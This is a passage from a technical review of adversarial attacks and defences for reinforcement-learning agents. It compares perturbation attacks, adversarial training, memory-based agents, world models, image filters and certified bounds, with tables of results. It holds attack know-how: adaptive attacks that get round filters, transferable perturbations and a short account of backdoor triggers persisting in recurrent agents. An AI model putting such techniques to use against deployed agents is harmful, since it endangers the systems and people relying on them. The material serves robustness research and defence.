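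One possible reason is that the penalty limits the size of each change in action but not its direction. An attacker who pushes the legs slightly the same way at every step can still turn the robot around. PA-AD was also the most damaging attack on SA-PPO in the other three tasks. On Walker, it lowered the return from 4,487 to 1,042, while the direct learned adversary lowered it to 2,908.

Li and colleagues retested SA-PPO on Ant in 2025, training 17 agents per method and reporting the median. Their SA-PPO agent earned 5,367 without an attack, 4,227 under the direct learned adversary and 2,355 under PA-AD. The PA-AD score is about 3,650 points above the −1,296 that Sun and colleagues found, a gap too large to explain by the choice of 50 test episodes. Li and colleagues' version of PA-AD was probably not weaker, since it lowered their ordinary PPO agent to −3,107, further than in the original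 tests. The difference probably comes from the trained agents or their settings. PA-AD still cut the SA-PPO agent's return by more than half, but the retest shows that Sun and colleagues' score is not typical of every agent trained with SA-PPO.

### Which changes of action matter

The DQN penalty requires the best action to lead by the same margin whether the alternative is harmless or disastrous. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight each possible mistake by its cost. Their method, RADIAL, first calculates lower and upper limits on every Q-value within the budget. For the chosen action a and each alternative y, it then adds the penalty

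(Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) × overlap,

where the overlap is the upper limit for y minus the lower limit for a, plus a safety margin of half the difference between their Q-values. A negative overlap counts as zero.

Suppose a state has Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and an attack could shift each by up to 0.8. The second action has an overlap of 2.7 − 1.2 + 0.05 = 1.55, but its Q-value is only 0.1 below the best, so the penalty is 1.55 × 0.1 = 0.155. The third has a smaller overlap, 1.3 − 1.2 + 0.75 = 0.85, but its Q-value is 1.5 below the best, so the penalty is 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275. Training therefore concentrates on preventing the agent from choosing the third action, which is the worse mistake.

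Because this weighting does not work for continuous actions, the PPO version calculates the lowest probability that an attack could give to each action that turned out well, and the highest it could give to each action that turned out badly. Training then improves these worst cases. Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL uses between a tenth and a half as much computation as Zhang and colleagues' methods and withstands perturbations up to five times as large.

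Liang and colleagues introduced WocaR in 2022. It estimates the agent's value under the worst attack and combines that estimate with a KL penalty like SA-PPO's, so it accounts for where a changed action leads as well as how much the action changes. Li and colleagues' retest compares all three defences, again with the natural return first and the lowest return under six attacks second.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
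|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

All three defences help in every task, but none is consistently the best. The newer methods do not clearly improve on SA-PPO, except for WocaR on HalfCheetah. In Walker, RADIAL lowers the natural return by almost half, and its attacked return is only 90 points higher. SA-PPO, which has the simplest penalty, never lowers the natural return by more than about 5 per cent in the four tasks.

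### Changes outside the budget

A policy trained to be smooth is smooth only within the perturbation budget used in training. If a white ball on a black screen moves by one pixel, a person would hardly notice, but some pixel values change from 0 to 1, which is 255 times the budget of 1/255. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with changes that require no knowledge of the agent: shifts of one or two pixels, rotations of a few degrees, blur, compression artefacts, and changes in brightness and perspective.

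On Korkmaz's scale of damage from 0 to 1, small shifts had an impact of 0.985 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, and rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 in BankHeist. These changes were often less visible than adversarial ones, as measured by a perceptual distance designed to match human perception. In Pong, a change of perspective at a distance of 0.014 did as much damage as a Carlini–Wagner attack at 0.613.

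Korkmaz also found that agents trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these everyday changes. There is no reason to expect the penalty to protect agents against shifts or rotations, but it is less clear why it should make them more vulnerable. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) likewise cites evidence that such training limits how well agents generalise. Oikarinen and colleagues, however, found that RADIAL agents stayed robust on game levels they had never played. The two results are compatible because the new levels came from the same game, with its usual graphics, and the attacks were still small pixel changes. Korkmaz's tests are more relevant to a robot whose camera may slip by a degree.

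### The price in natural return

An alternative to penalising changes is to train the agent directly for the highest return under the strongest attack. Li and colleagues found that this lowers the natural return by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 on Walker, 72 on HalfCheetah and 68 on Ant. Judging robustness by percentage loss favours agents that earn little even without an attack. On Ant, the directly trained agent loses less than 4 per cent under the worst attack, but its natural return is only 1,709, while the SA-PPO agent earns 2,355 under its own worst attack. SA-PPO earns more under attack than direct worst-case training in three of the four tasks.

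Under Li and colleagues' narrower threat model, the best policy is the same with and without an attacker, so robustness should not reduce the return. They attribute the lost return to the path training takes. Gradient-based training improves a policy in small steps. A slow, cautious walk and a fast, well-controlled run may both be robust, but the policies between them may be easy to attack. Training against the strongest attacker gives these intermediate policies very low values, so the agent stops at the cautious walk. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended at a similarly poor solution.

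Their remedy, BARPO, trains the agent against a weaker attacker. Like MAD, this attacker changes the agent's action distribution as much as possible instead of minimising its return. The agent learns to earn reward despite these changes, and the algorithm mixes in ordinary training. BARPO's worst returns were the best of the methods compared in all four tasks: 1,340 on Hopper, 2,699 on Walker, 3,181 on HalfCheetah and 2,825 on Ant. Its natural returns were close to or above those of ordinary PPO. Its lead over the next-best method was only 4 per cent on Hopper but 154 per cent on Walker. These results don't include a retest of BARPO by another group, and SA-PPO's history is a reason to wait for one.

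*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also weakens the attacker during training, but adjusts its strength from state to state. Suppose the agent could earn 100 from one state without an attack and 20 under the strongest one. If training must preserve 60 per cent of the difference, the agent must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 under the attack. A critic estimates the return for different attack sizes, and the algorithm looks for the largest size that meets this requirement. The attack can therefore be stronger on open ground than on the narrow bridge.

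The experiment started with a trained HalfCheetah agent and used a variant of FGSM to attack it. Agents trained with a fixed attack size became robust only to attacks of about that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, and preserving 60 per cent of the difference gave higher returns than either, with or without an attack. This supports the view that excessively strong attacks caused some of the early failures of adversarial training. But the experiment covered only one robot, with three agents per setting and a myopic attack.

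### Robust training or cautious decisions

A trained network is not the only possible source of robustness, because an agent can also allow for an attack when it chooses an action. Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning keeps a set M of all the true states that fit the agent's observations and actions so far. It then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value,

arg max over a of min over s in M of Q(s, a).

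Suppose the agent may be in either of two places, A or B. Going right is worth 5 in A and −10 in B, while going up is worth 4 in A and 3 in B. An ordinary agent that believes it is in A goes right. The pessimistic agent compares the worst case for each action, −10 for right and 3 for up, and goes up.

The original method uses this rule both in training and when the agent acts. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated these uses. Their variant, PB-GT, collects data under attack with the cautious rule but learns ordinary Q-values from the true states. They tested each set of Q-values with both the cautious rule and the greedy rule. The first tests used a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 per step. The attacker could report any neighbouring cell as the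 agent's position. The table gives average returns over 500 trained agents. The last column uses each agent's worst result across 21 learned attackers and the case with no attack.

| Q-values | Rule for acting | No attack | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | greedy | 7 | −969 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | cautious | −687 | −744 |

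Most of the protection came from the rule for choosing actions. With the greedy rule, training on attacked data made almost no difference. PB-GT learns how good each action is in the true state, but accurate values don't help an agent that looks up the wrong state. Adversarial training can therefore also fail without spoiling the learning.

The cautious rule greatly reduced performance on this grid. Without an attack, 70 per cent of the cautious agent's episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, because it could seldom rule out being next to a bomb. But an error of one cell is large on a 5 × 5 grid. In a continuous version with smaller errors, the cautious agent earned 3.7 without an attack and the ordinary one 4.1. When an attacker searched for the observation leading to the worst action, the cautious agent earned 2.0 and the ordinary one −20.8.

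Ten-step PGD would not have revealed this difference. It changed the ordinary agent's preferred action in 28 per cent of the states the agent visited but left the agent's return at 4.1. The cautious rule also relied on earlier observations to exclude some of the states within ε of the current observation. When Venkatesh and colleagues made the agent consider all of those states, its return under the searching attacker fell to −26.0, lower than the ordinary agent's.

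## Agents with memory: protection and point of attack

The cautious agent that Venkatesh and colleagues tested was safe only while it could use earlier observations to rule out some of its possible positions. Most of the other agents discussed so far remembered only the last few frames of a video game. An agent with a recurrent network can check a false observation against earlier ones from the whole episode, but the false observation also enters its memory and may affect decisions long after the attack stops.

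Even a memory that holds a single number can both protect an agent and give an attacker a target. One example is hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + 0.2xₜ, a running average of the readings xₜ. If an attacker raises one reading by 1, the memory rises by only 0.2. If the attacker alternately raises and lowers the readings by 1, the errors mostly cancel and the memory ends up about 0.11 away from its correct value. But if the attacker raises every reading by 1, the memory eventually shifts by the full 1, and 0.11 of that shift remains after ten clean readings. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of errors that are rare or vary in direction, but it doesn't protect against a steady error and prolongs the damage after the attack stops.

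### Why a false observation calls for memory

When the victim is fixed, finding the worst attack is an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that when the attacker is fixed, finding the defender's best policy is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent never sees the true state s and instead receives an observation o with probability O(o|s). Here the observation is the altered state ŝ, and O(ŝ|s) is the probability that the attacker shows ŝ when the true state is s. An opponent that pushes the robot is easier to defend against in this respect, because the agent still sees the true state.

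The best policy in an ordinary decision process needs only the current state, but in a POMDP it usually needs the history. Suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells must reach cell 3, and the attacker reports "cell 3" when the agent is in cell 2 or cell 4. An agent without memory has to treat the two cases alike, although it should move right from cell 2 and left from cell 4. An agent that remembers starting in cell 1 and taking one step to the right can infer that it is in cell 2. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the standard view of a recurrent policy, in which the hidden state compresses past observations and actions into a belief about the true state.

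Zhang and colleagues tested this on the small grid where their adversary had kept an agent walking into traps. They gave the grid and the adversary to SARSOP, a program that solves small POMDPs. It produced a controller with eight internal states, or three bits of memory. The controller almost cancelled the attack and earned close to the highest possible reward.

The solver was given the exact adversary the controller would face. Zhang and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the controller, so the result does not show that eight states are enough against every adversary.

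Zhang and colleagues' proof also keeps the assumption from their 2020 paper that the attacker's perturbation depends only on the true state. They justified it there by noting that a trained network's weights are fixed, so the same state always leads to the same perturbation. This reasoning fails for an LSTM agent, because FGSM can perturb the same state differently on each visit.

### Training the agent and its attacker in turn

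No solver can handle a POMDP as large as a walking robot's, so Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an LSTM and let it learn to use its history. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the agent against an adversary that keeps adapting to it. ATLA repeats two steps. It first holds the adversary fixed, lets the agent act on observations the adversary has altered, and updates the agent with PPO. It then holds the agent fixed and updates the adversary, also with PPO, to lower the agent's reward.

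The agent learns from the altered observations. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the true states in its updates, which gave worse results. This fits the theory, since an agent that will see only misleading observations has to learn what they imply.

They trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. The table lists the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including the directly learned adversary.

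| Agent | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness only) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
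| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

An LSTM alone gave little protection, and the adversary still made Ant and HalfCheetah run backwards. Adding an LSTM to ordinary PPO changed the worst return by +148 on Hopper, +173 on Walker, −226 on HalfCheetah and +359 on Ant. Adding one to ATLA, which trains the agent with an attacker, changed it by +248, +1,006, +315 and +683 on the same tasks. Memory helped more in every task when the agent had trained with an attacker, although the HalfCheetah gain is small compared with the variation between episodes.

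Weaker attacks would have given a different impression of the LSTM agents. This table gives the returns of ordinary PPO agents under three attacks:

| Agent | MAD | RS | Direct learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, no memory | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, LSTM | 3,800 | 1,069 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah, no memory | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, LSTM | 4,768 | 2,899 | −886 |

The LSTM seemed to make both robots much more robust to the two myopic attacks. One likely reason is that an LSTM agent's action depends partly on its memory, so altering the current observation changes the action less. A learned adversary can build up an error over many steps, and against it the apparent protection disappears completely on HalfCheetah.

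The smoothness regulariser raised the worst return on Ant from 716 to 3,765 but made almost no difference on Walker. It was also not a substitute for adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues increased the smoothness penalty's weight in SA-PPO on Hopper, the agent still did not match their ATLA agents under attack, and at the largest weight its return without an attack fell to 1,436. They did not test an agent with ATLA and smoothness but no LSTM, so it is unclear how much memory contributes to the best results in the table.

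The ATLA agents also trained for longer in three of the tasks, for 5 million steps instead of 2 million. Zhang and colleagues report that longer training does not help ordinary agents under strong attacks, so the extra training probably does not explain the difference.

### A stronger adversary at the test and in training

PA-AD, which combines a learned planner with FGSM, undid much of this progress. Sun and colleagues used it to attack the strongest version of ATLA, which has both the LSTM and the smoothness penalty. They also trained new agents by the same alternating scheme with PA-AD as the adversary, and called this method PA-ATLA.

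| Agent | Attack | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | Direct learned adversary | 1,772 | 3,663 | 5,058 | 3,765 |
| ATLA | PA-AD | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | Direct learned adversary | 1,529 | 3,450 | 4,872 | 3,694 |
| PA-ATLA | PA-AD | 2,521 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

On Ant, PA-AD reduced the ATLA agent's return from 5,359 without an attack to 220. The agent had trained against the direct adversary, which is much weaker than PA-AD on this robot, so it had probably never encountered the kind of misleading observations that PA-AD produces. The PA-ATLA agent had trained on such observations, and its return under the same attack was 2,986. Its return without an attack was 5,469, so the extra robustness did not reduce its performance in normal use. PA-ATLA also needed fewer training steps than ATLA.

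The Hopper results show the risk of testing an agent only with the attacker it trained against. The PA-ATLA agent earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older direct adversary, less than the ATLA agent earned under that same adversary. Neither kind of training covers all the perturbations within the budget, and a later attack may reduce the 2,986 on Ant as PA-AD reduced the 3,765.

### Agents that learn a model of their world

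In these robot experiments, memory was an addition to an agent that could already do its task without it. For agents in the Dreamer family, it is a basic part of the design. They learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to their actions, and improve their policy by practising on sequences that the model imagines. At each time step, such an agent works as follows:

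1. The encoder turns the camera image oₜ into a shorter list of numbers, eₜ.
2. The recurrent part computes a state hₜ from the previous state and action. From hₜ, the model predicts what it is about to see, as a probability distribution p(zₜ) called the prior.
3. The agent combines hₜ with eₜ to correct this prediction. The result is the posterior q(zₜ), from which it draws zₜ.
4. The actor chooses an action from zₜ and hₜ together. The critic estimates the value of the situation from the same numbers.

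A false image therefore affects the current action through zₜ and later actions through the next recurrent state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give a hypothetical example of where this could lead. A robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle, its internal state loses the obstacle's position, and the model predicts a clear path.

A linear approximation makes the dependence on the past explicit. If δₖ is the change to the image at step k, the change in the action at step t is roughly

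Δaₜ ≈ Σₖ≤ₜ H·(Aₜ·Aₜ₋₁·…·Aₖ₊₁)·Bₖ·δₖ.

Bₖ measures how strongly the image at step k affects the state, each A measures how strongly one state affects the next, and H measures how strongly the state affects the action. In the running average above, B is 0.2 and every A is 0.8. An attacker who alters every image contributes to every term of the sum.

This formula comes from *ARB4WM*, a benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), who are a different group from the one behind ATLA. They attacked Dreamer and three variants that learn their internal representations in different ways: R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. They used ten MetaWorld tasks, in which a robot arm presses buttons, slides plates or opens windows, and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which include walking, catching a ball and balancing a pole. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent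 of the arm tasks and scored 859 to 943 out of 1,000 on the others.

### Five targets inside the agent

The attacker has full access to the agent and can aim at any part of it. Junjian Zhang and colleagues wrote one loss for each of five targets. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged over several budgets and over FGSM and PGD. The last column shows in how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each loss did the most damage.

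| Attack | Quantity the attacker raises | Arm tasks | Control tasks | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 0.873 | 0.819 | not counted |
| Policy divergence | KL(π_clean ‖ π_attacked) | 0.587 | 0.351 | 12 |
| Policy entropy | entropy of π_attacked | 0.468 | 0.381 | 28 |
| Value suppression | −V(zₜ, hₜ) | 0.497 | 0.350 | 32 |
| Latent drift | ‖zₜ − zₜ_clean‖² + ‖hₜ − hₜ_clean‖² | 0.597 | 0.391 | 4 |
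| Dynamics consistency | KL(q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)) | 0.651 | 0.421 | 4 |

Policy divergence is similar to the MAD attack. Policy entropy makes the agent's choice of action more random. Latent drift moves the agent's internal state as far as possible from its normal value. Dynamics consistency widens the gap between what the model predicted and what it infers from the image.

Value suppression, which lowers the critic's estimate, works against Dreamer even though the critic doesn't choose actions during the test. A similar attack on PPO robots was weaker than random noise in two of four tasks. The difference is probably that the PPO robots had separate policy and value networks, so an observation that misled one could leave the other unaffected. Dreamer's actor and critic use the same internal state, so an image that lowers the critic's estimate also changes the actor's input.

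Attacks on the memory were rarely the strongest, although in theory they can do damage that an attack on the current action would not. For example, a sign at the start of a corridor might show an agent which way to turn at the far end. The agent walks straight ahead as it passes the sign, whatever the sign shows, so altering the sign would not increase policy divergence at that point. An attack on the hidden state, however, could make the agent remember the wrong direction.

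But latent drift increases with any movement of the state, harmful or not, just as MAD increases with any change of action. It also covers only the current time step. In Dreamer's design, hₜ depends only on earlier images, so altering the current image cannot change the second term of the loss. So the weak results for this loss do not show that memory is a poor target.

### FGSM and PGD on recurrent agents

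Junjian Zhang and colleagues tested each loss with one FGSM step and with ten PGD steps of ε/10. They report that PGD does more damage, but their tables average the two methods, so they don't show how much more. Steps this small can leave part of the perturbation budget unused, as in the RoAd-RL benchmark, so PGD's advantage here suggests that recomputing the gradient finds better directions.

Part of the advantage may come from the losses. Like MAD, policy divergence and latent drift have zero gradient at the clean image, where FGSM starts. The random draw of zₜ, or a memory that earlier attacks have already changed, could make the gradient nonzero. Without either, FGSM's single step could leave the image unchanged.

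The budgets are also much larger than in the Atari experiments. The tests of different attack schedules used ε of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 10, 20 and 31 brightness levels, and a person would notice the larger changes. Random noise of the same size did far less damage, so the direction of the change still matters greatly.

Even so, these scores may overstate the agents' robustness, because the attack settings were fixed. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to search for the best attack method, number of steps and other settings for each task. Against DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, this search produced a normalised loss of reward of 1.034 on Atari games, compared with 0.497 for the comparison search. On control tasks, the loss was 0.682, compared with 0.319. The program could also choose the perturbation budget within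 a permitted range, so some of the extra loss may come from larger perturbations.

The attacks also transferred between agents. In a task where a simulated arm has to reach a target, changes computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE reduced the other agents' average scores to about 0.24, and changes computed on Dreamer reduced them to about 0.45. Value suppression and policy entropy transferred best. The agents share a design, which probably makes transfer easier.

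### What remains after the attack stops

Junjian Zhang and colleagues attacked only some of the frames in four control tasks to see how damage builds up over time. The scores below are averages over the five losses.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
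| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

With random noise on every sixth frame, the two agents scored 0.96 and 0.95, a reasonable estimate of their normal level. Attacking the first half lowered R2-Dreamer's score by about 0.25, and attacking the second half lowered it by about 0.18. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the drops were 0.32 and 0.19. Both attacks alter the same number of frames, but an early attack has more time to affect what follows.

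Junjian Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to false information that stays in the recurrent state. That is plausible, but an attack's effects can also persist in the agent's surroundings. If an attack makes a walking robot fall, the robot is still on the ground when the attack stops, and even an agent without memory would lose reward while getting up. An agent that is already standing steadily may also be harder to throw off balance than one that has just started.

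A simple experiment, which the benchmark does not include, could separate these causes. When the attack stops, the tester would leave the robot where it is but replace the agent's hidden state with one computed from the clean images of the same episode. Any improvement would measure the damage stored in memory.

Backdoors, another kind of attack, provide some evidence of persistence. The attacker tampers with an agent's training so that a visible trigger later makes the agent take a chosen action. In two recurrent agents described in *TrojanWorld* (2026), the trigger's influence lasted after the trigger had disappeared from view and could fade gradually as clean images arrived. *TrojanWorld* presents the recurrent state as a plausible explanation and does not claim that every agent behaves this way. A backdoored agent has also learned to respond to the trigger, so its memory may hold the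 effect for longer than an ordinary agent's would.

Scattered attacks did much less damage when they hit every fourth frame instead of every second. Attacking half the frames lowered R2-Dreamer's performance by about 0.22, roughly the same as attacking half the episode in one block. Attacking a quarter of the frames lowered it by only about 0.03, although a quarter of the loss from a full attack would be 0.11. Three clean frames in a row were apparently enough for the agent to mostly recover.

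The running average from the start of this section behaves similarly if the agent can tolerate small errors. Raising every second reading by 1 makes the memory too high by 0.44 to 0.56, while raising every fourth reading makes it too high by 0.17 to 0.34. A controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.4 would fail under the first attack and withstand the second. For a robot with an unreliable camera, the number of good frames between bad ones may therefore matter more than the total number of bad frames.

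### Filtering the images

Cleaning each image before it reaches the agent would protect the memory as well as the current action. Junjian Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, added random noise, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They measured the share of the lost performance that each method restored. If an attack lowers a score from 900 to 300 and a method raises it to 500, the recovery is 200/600, or one third.

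JPEG compression and the median filter restored the most performance when the attacker ignored them. They lost much of this benefit against an adaptive attacker, who computes the gradient through the filter, or through an approximation where the filter has no usable gradient. Added noise lost less of its effect under the adaptive attack, but only because it had helped little in the first place, and in some cases it made the agent perform worse.

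The benefit also depended on the task. Filters helped most when the arm had to slide a plate, where the plate and the goal remain recognisable in a blurred image. They helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The pole is thin and the agent needs its exact angle, so a filter can remove the same detail that the attack targets.

### Memory needs practice with misleading inputs

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Dreamer agents trained on clean images, and the PPO agents with an LSTM that also failed against strong attacks had no adversarial training either. Memory became a clear advantage only for agents that had trained on false observations and could learn how much weight to give the current observation.

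An agent trained on clean data gains nothing by discounting its observations, so the best use of its memory is to fill in what they leave out, such as the speed of a moving object. An agent trained against an attacker can learn to discount an observation that doesn't fit its recent movements. This explanation fits the returns, but Zhang and colleagues did not examine what their LSTM agents had stored.

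Agents can sometimes recover without having trained against an attacker, as the Dreamer agents did when only every fourth frame was false. Such training also does not always protect an agent. PA-AD brought the ATLA agent's score on Ant close to zero because that agent had trained against a weaker attacker.

Errors that change little from one step to the next may be a particular problem, since averaging cannot remove them. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) studies attackers whose perturbations must each stay within ε and close to the previous one. These attackers have fewer options than under the usual threat model, yet they still did considerable harm to agents trained to be robust.

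### The comparison nobody has made

ARB4WM cannot show whether memory makes an agent more or less vulnerable, because all four of its agents have memory. The ATLA experiments include matched agents with and without an LSTM. ATLA's adversary also had an LSTM, so it could learn by trial and error to exploit the victims' memory. But both this adversary and PA-AD's planner received only the true state of the environment, not the victim's hidden state.

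A grid experiment by Venkatesh and colleagues suggests that seeing an agent's memory could help an attacker. Their cautious agent's memory is a list of the cells it might be in. The agent earned an average of −159 points against attackers that saw only its true position, and −435 against attackers that also saw the list. An ordinary agent without memory earned −612 against attackers trained to attack it. The cautious agent's advantage shrank from 453 points to 177 when attackers could see the list.

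These figures come from an unusual agent, which did even worse with no attacker because correct reports left it with more possible cells to account for than false ones did (3.6 on average instead of 2.5). Its memory is also an exact list that follows fixed rules, whereas an LSTM's hidden state is learned and can be wrong in ways that the rules exclude. Venkatesh and colleagues tried and failed to give a pole-balancing agent a learned recurrent belief.

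A fair test of whether memory protects an agent would compare two agents that differ only in whether they have memory, both trained against equally strong adversaries. The attacker would see the hidden state and learn, over whole episodes, which early changes harm the agent later. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports combining memory with adversarial training, but not relying on memory alone as a defence.

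## Certificates for agents: from single actions to whole episodes

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, as SA-PPO did against PA-AD. A certificate is a proof about every observation within the budget, so no later attack with the same budget can invalidate it, but it does not cover anything outside that budget.

Researchers can now certify single actions with modest computation. Certifying the return of a whole episode is much harder, because a changed action also changes which states come next.

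### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a neuron computes y = 2x₁ − x₂, and an attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest possible y is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Both are 0.3 from the midpoint, and 0.3 equals the attacker's budget of 0.1 per input times the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1. FGSM shifts a linear score by the same amount, so the bound is exact for a single neuron.

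Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, using each layer's ranges as inputs to the next. The ranges soon become too wide because they do not record that neurons share inputs. Let y be the Q-value of action A, and let action B have the Q-value z = 2x₁ + x₂, which ranges from 1.0 to 1.6. An interval bound certifies B if B's lowest possible Q-value exceeds the highest of every rival. Here B's lowest and A's highest are both 1.0, so the proof fails. Yet z − y = 2x₂, so B always leads by at least 0.4. The proof fails because it compares the lowest z, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest y, which requires x₁ = 0.6.

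Linear relaxation avoids this error by expressing each neuron's bounds as linear formulas in the inputs, so that shared terms cancel. Activation functions are not linear, so the method bounds them with straight lines. A common activation function, the ReLU, outputs its input v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. If v can range from −0.2 to 0.6, the output never exceeds the line 0.75v + 0.15 and never falls below 0. Using these two lines in place of the ReLU keeps every formula linear. The resulting bounds are valid but not always exact. For example, at v = 0 the upper line gives 0.15, while the ReLU outputs 0.

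According to Zhang and colleagues, interval bounds take about twice as long to compute as the network's ordinary output, and the tightest relaxations can take a few orders of magnitude longer. For SA-DQN, their DQN trained for smoothness, they combined interval bounds with a linear relaxation, which takes only a few times as long as running the network.

### Agents that resist attacks without a proof

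Zhang and colleagues measured the share of an agent's actions that were certified not to change under any attack of one brightness level (ε = 1/255). For SA-DQN agents trained with convex relaxation, the share was 100 per cent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner. For those trained with PGD, it was zero in all four games, even though the Pong agent still won by the maximum score under attack.

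A certification rate of zero can occur even when no attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose for a network that did not train with them. On RoadRunner, the bounds certified fewer than half of the actions of the agent trained with convex relaxation, but a 50-step PGD attack left its score of about 44,600 unchanged. The true worst case lies somewhere in the wide gap between what the attack achieved and what the bounds could rule out.

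The earlier *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) also uses interval bounds in training, but splits the agent into two networks. One learns Q-values as usual. The other, the student, plays the game and learns to choose the first network's preferred action for every observation within the budget, so the robustness training does not directly interfere with learning Q-values. During training, the budget grows from zero to one brightness level.

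For each state, Fischer and colleagues then searched for the largest change at which they could still certify the action. The table gives averages over 15 games, with the certified change measured in brightness levels.

| Game | Ordinary DQN, score | Student, score | Student, average certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
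| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

The ordinary DQN's average certified change was 0.001 levels or less in every game. Fischer and colleagues describe the student as certifiably robust to changes of one level, but its averages, which all exceed one level, cannot establish this because individual states may fall below one. In Pong, for example, the average would also be 1.08 if half of the states had a certified change of 2.1 and the other half 0.05. The student also scored much lower in Pong than one trained with PGD, which scored 16.7. This loss was avoidable, since SA-DQN later achieved a perfect score there with every action certified.

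### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

Bounds can also guide an agent while it acts. Lütjens, Everett and How introduced this idea in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At each step, their method calculates the lowest Q-value each action could have, assuming the true state lies within ε of the observation. The agent then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

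The rule works with an existing DQN without further training. It resembles the cautious rule that Venkatesh and colleagues tested, but it uses only the current observation and does not use earlier ones to rule out positions.

The guarantee concerns the network's estimate of the return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that proving this estimate cannot fall below a certain value does not make a dangerous action safe if the network overrates it. The method also depends on fairly tight bounds. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, consider it suitable only for small observations. They tested a version of it on pole balancing (4 numbers per observation) and motorway driving (25 numbers), but not on Atari games.

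### One uncertified step

If the game involves no chance and a bound certifies every action in an unattacked episode, the return is certain too. The attacker cannot change the first action, so the second state is the same as before, and so on to the end. The argument breaks down at the first uncertified step. Here is a small game with two decisions:

| State | Largest budget at which the best action is certain | Best action leads to | Other action leads to |
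|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | state A | state B |
| A | 0.6 | return of 10 | return of 7 |
| B | 0.2 | return of 8 | return of 1 |

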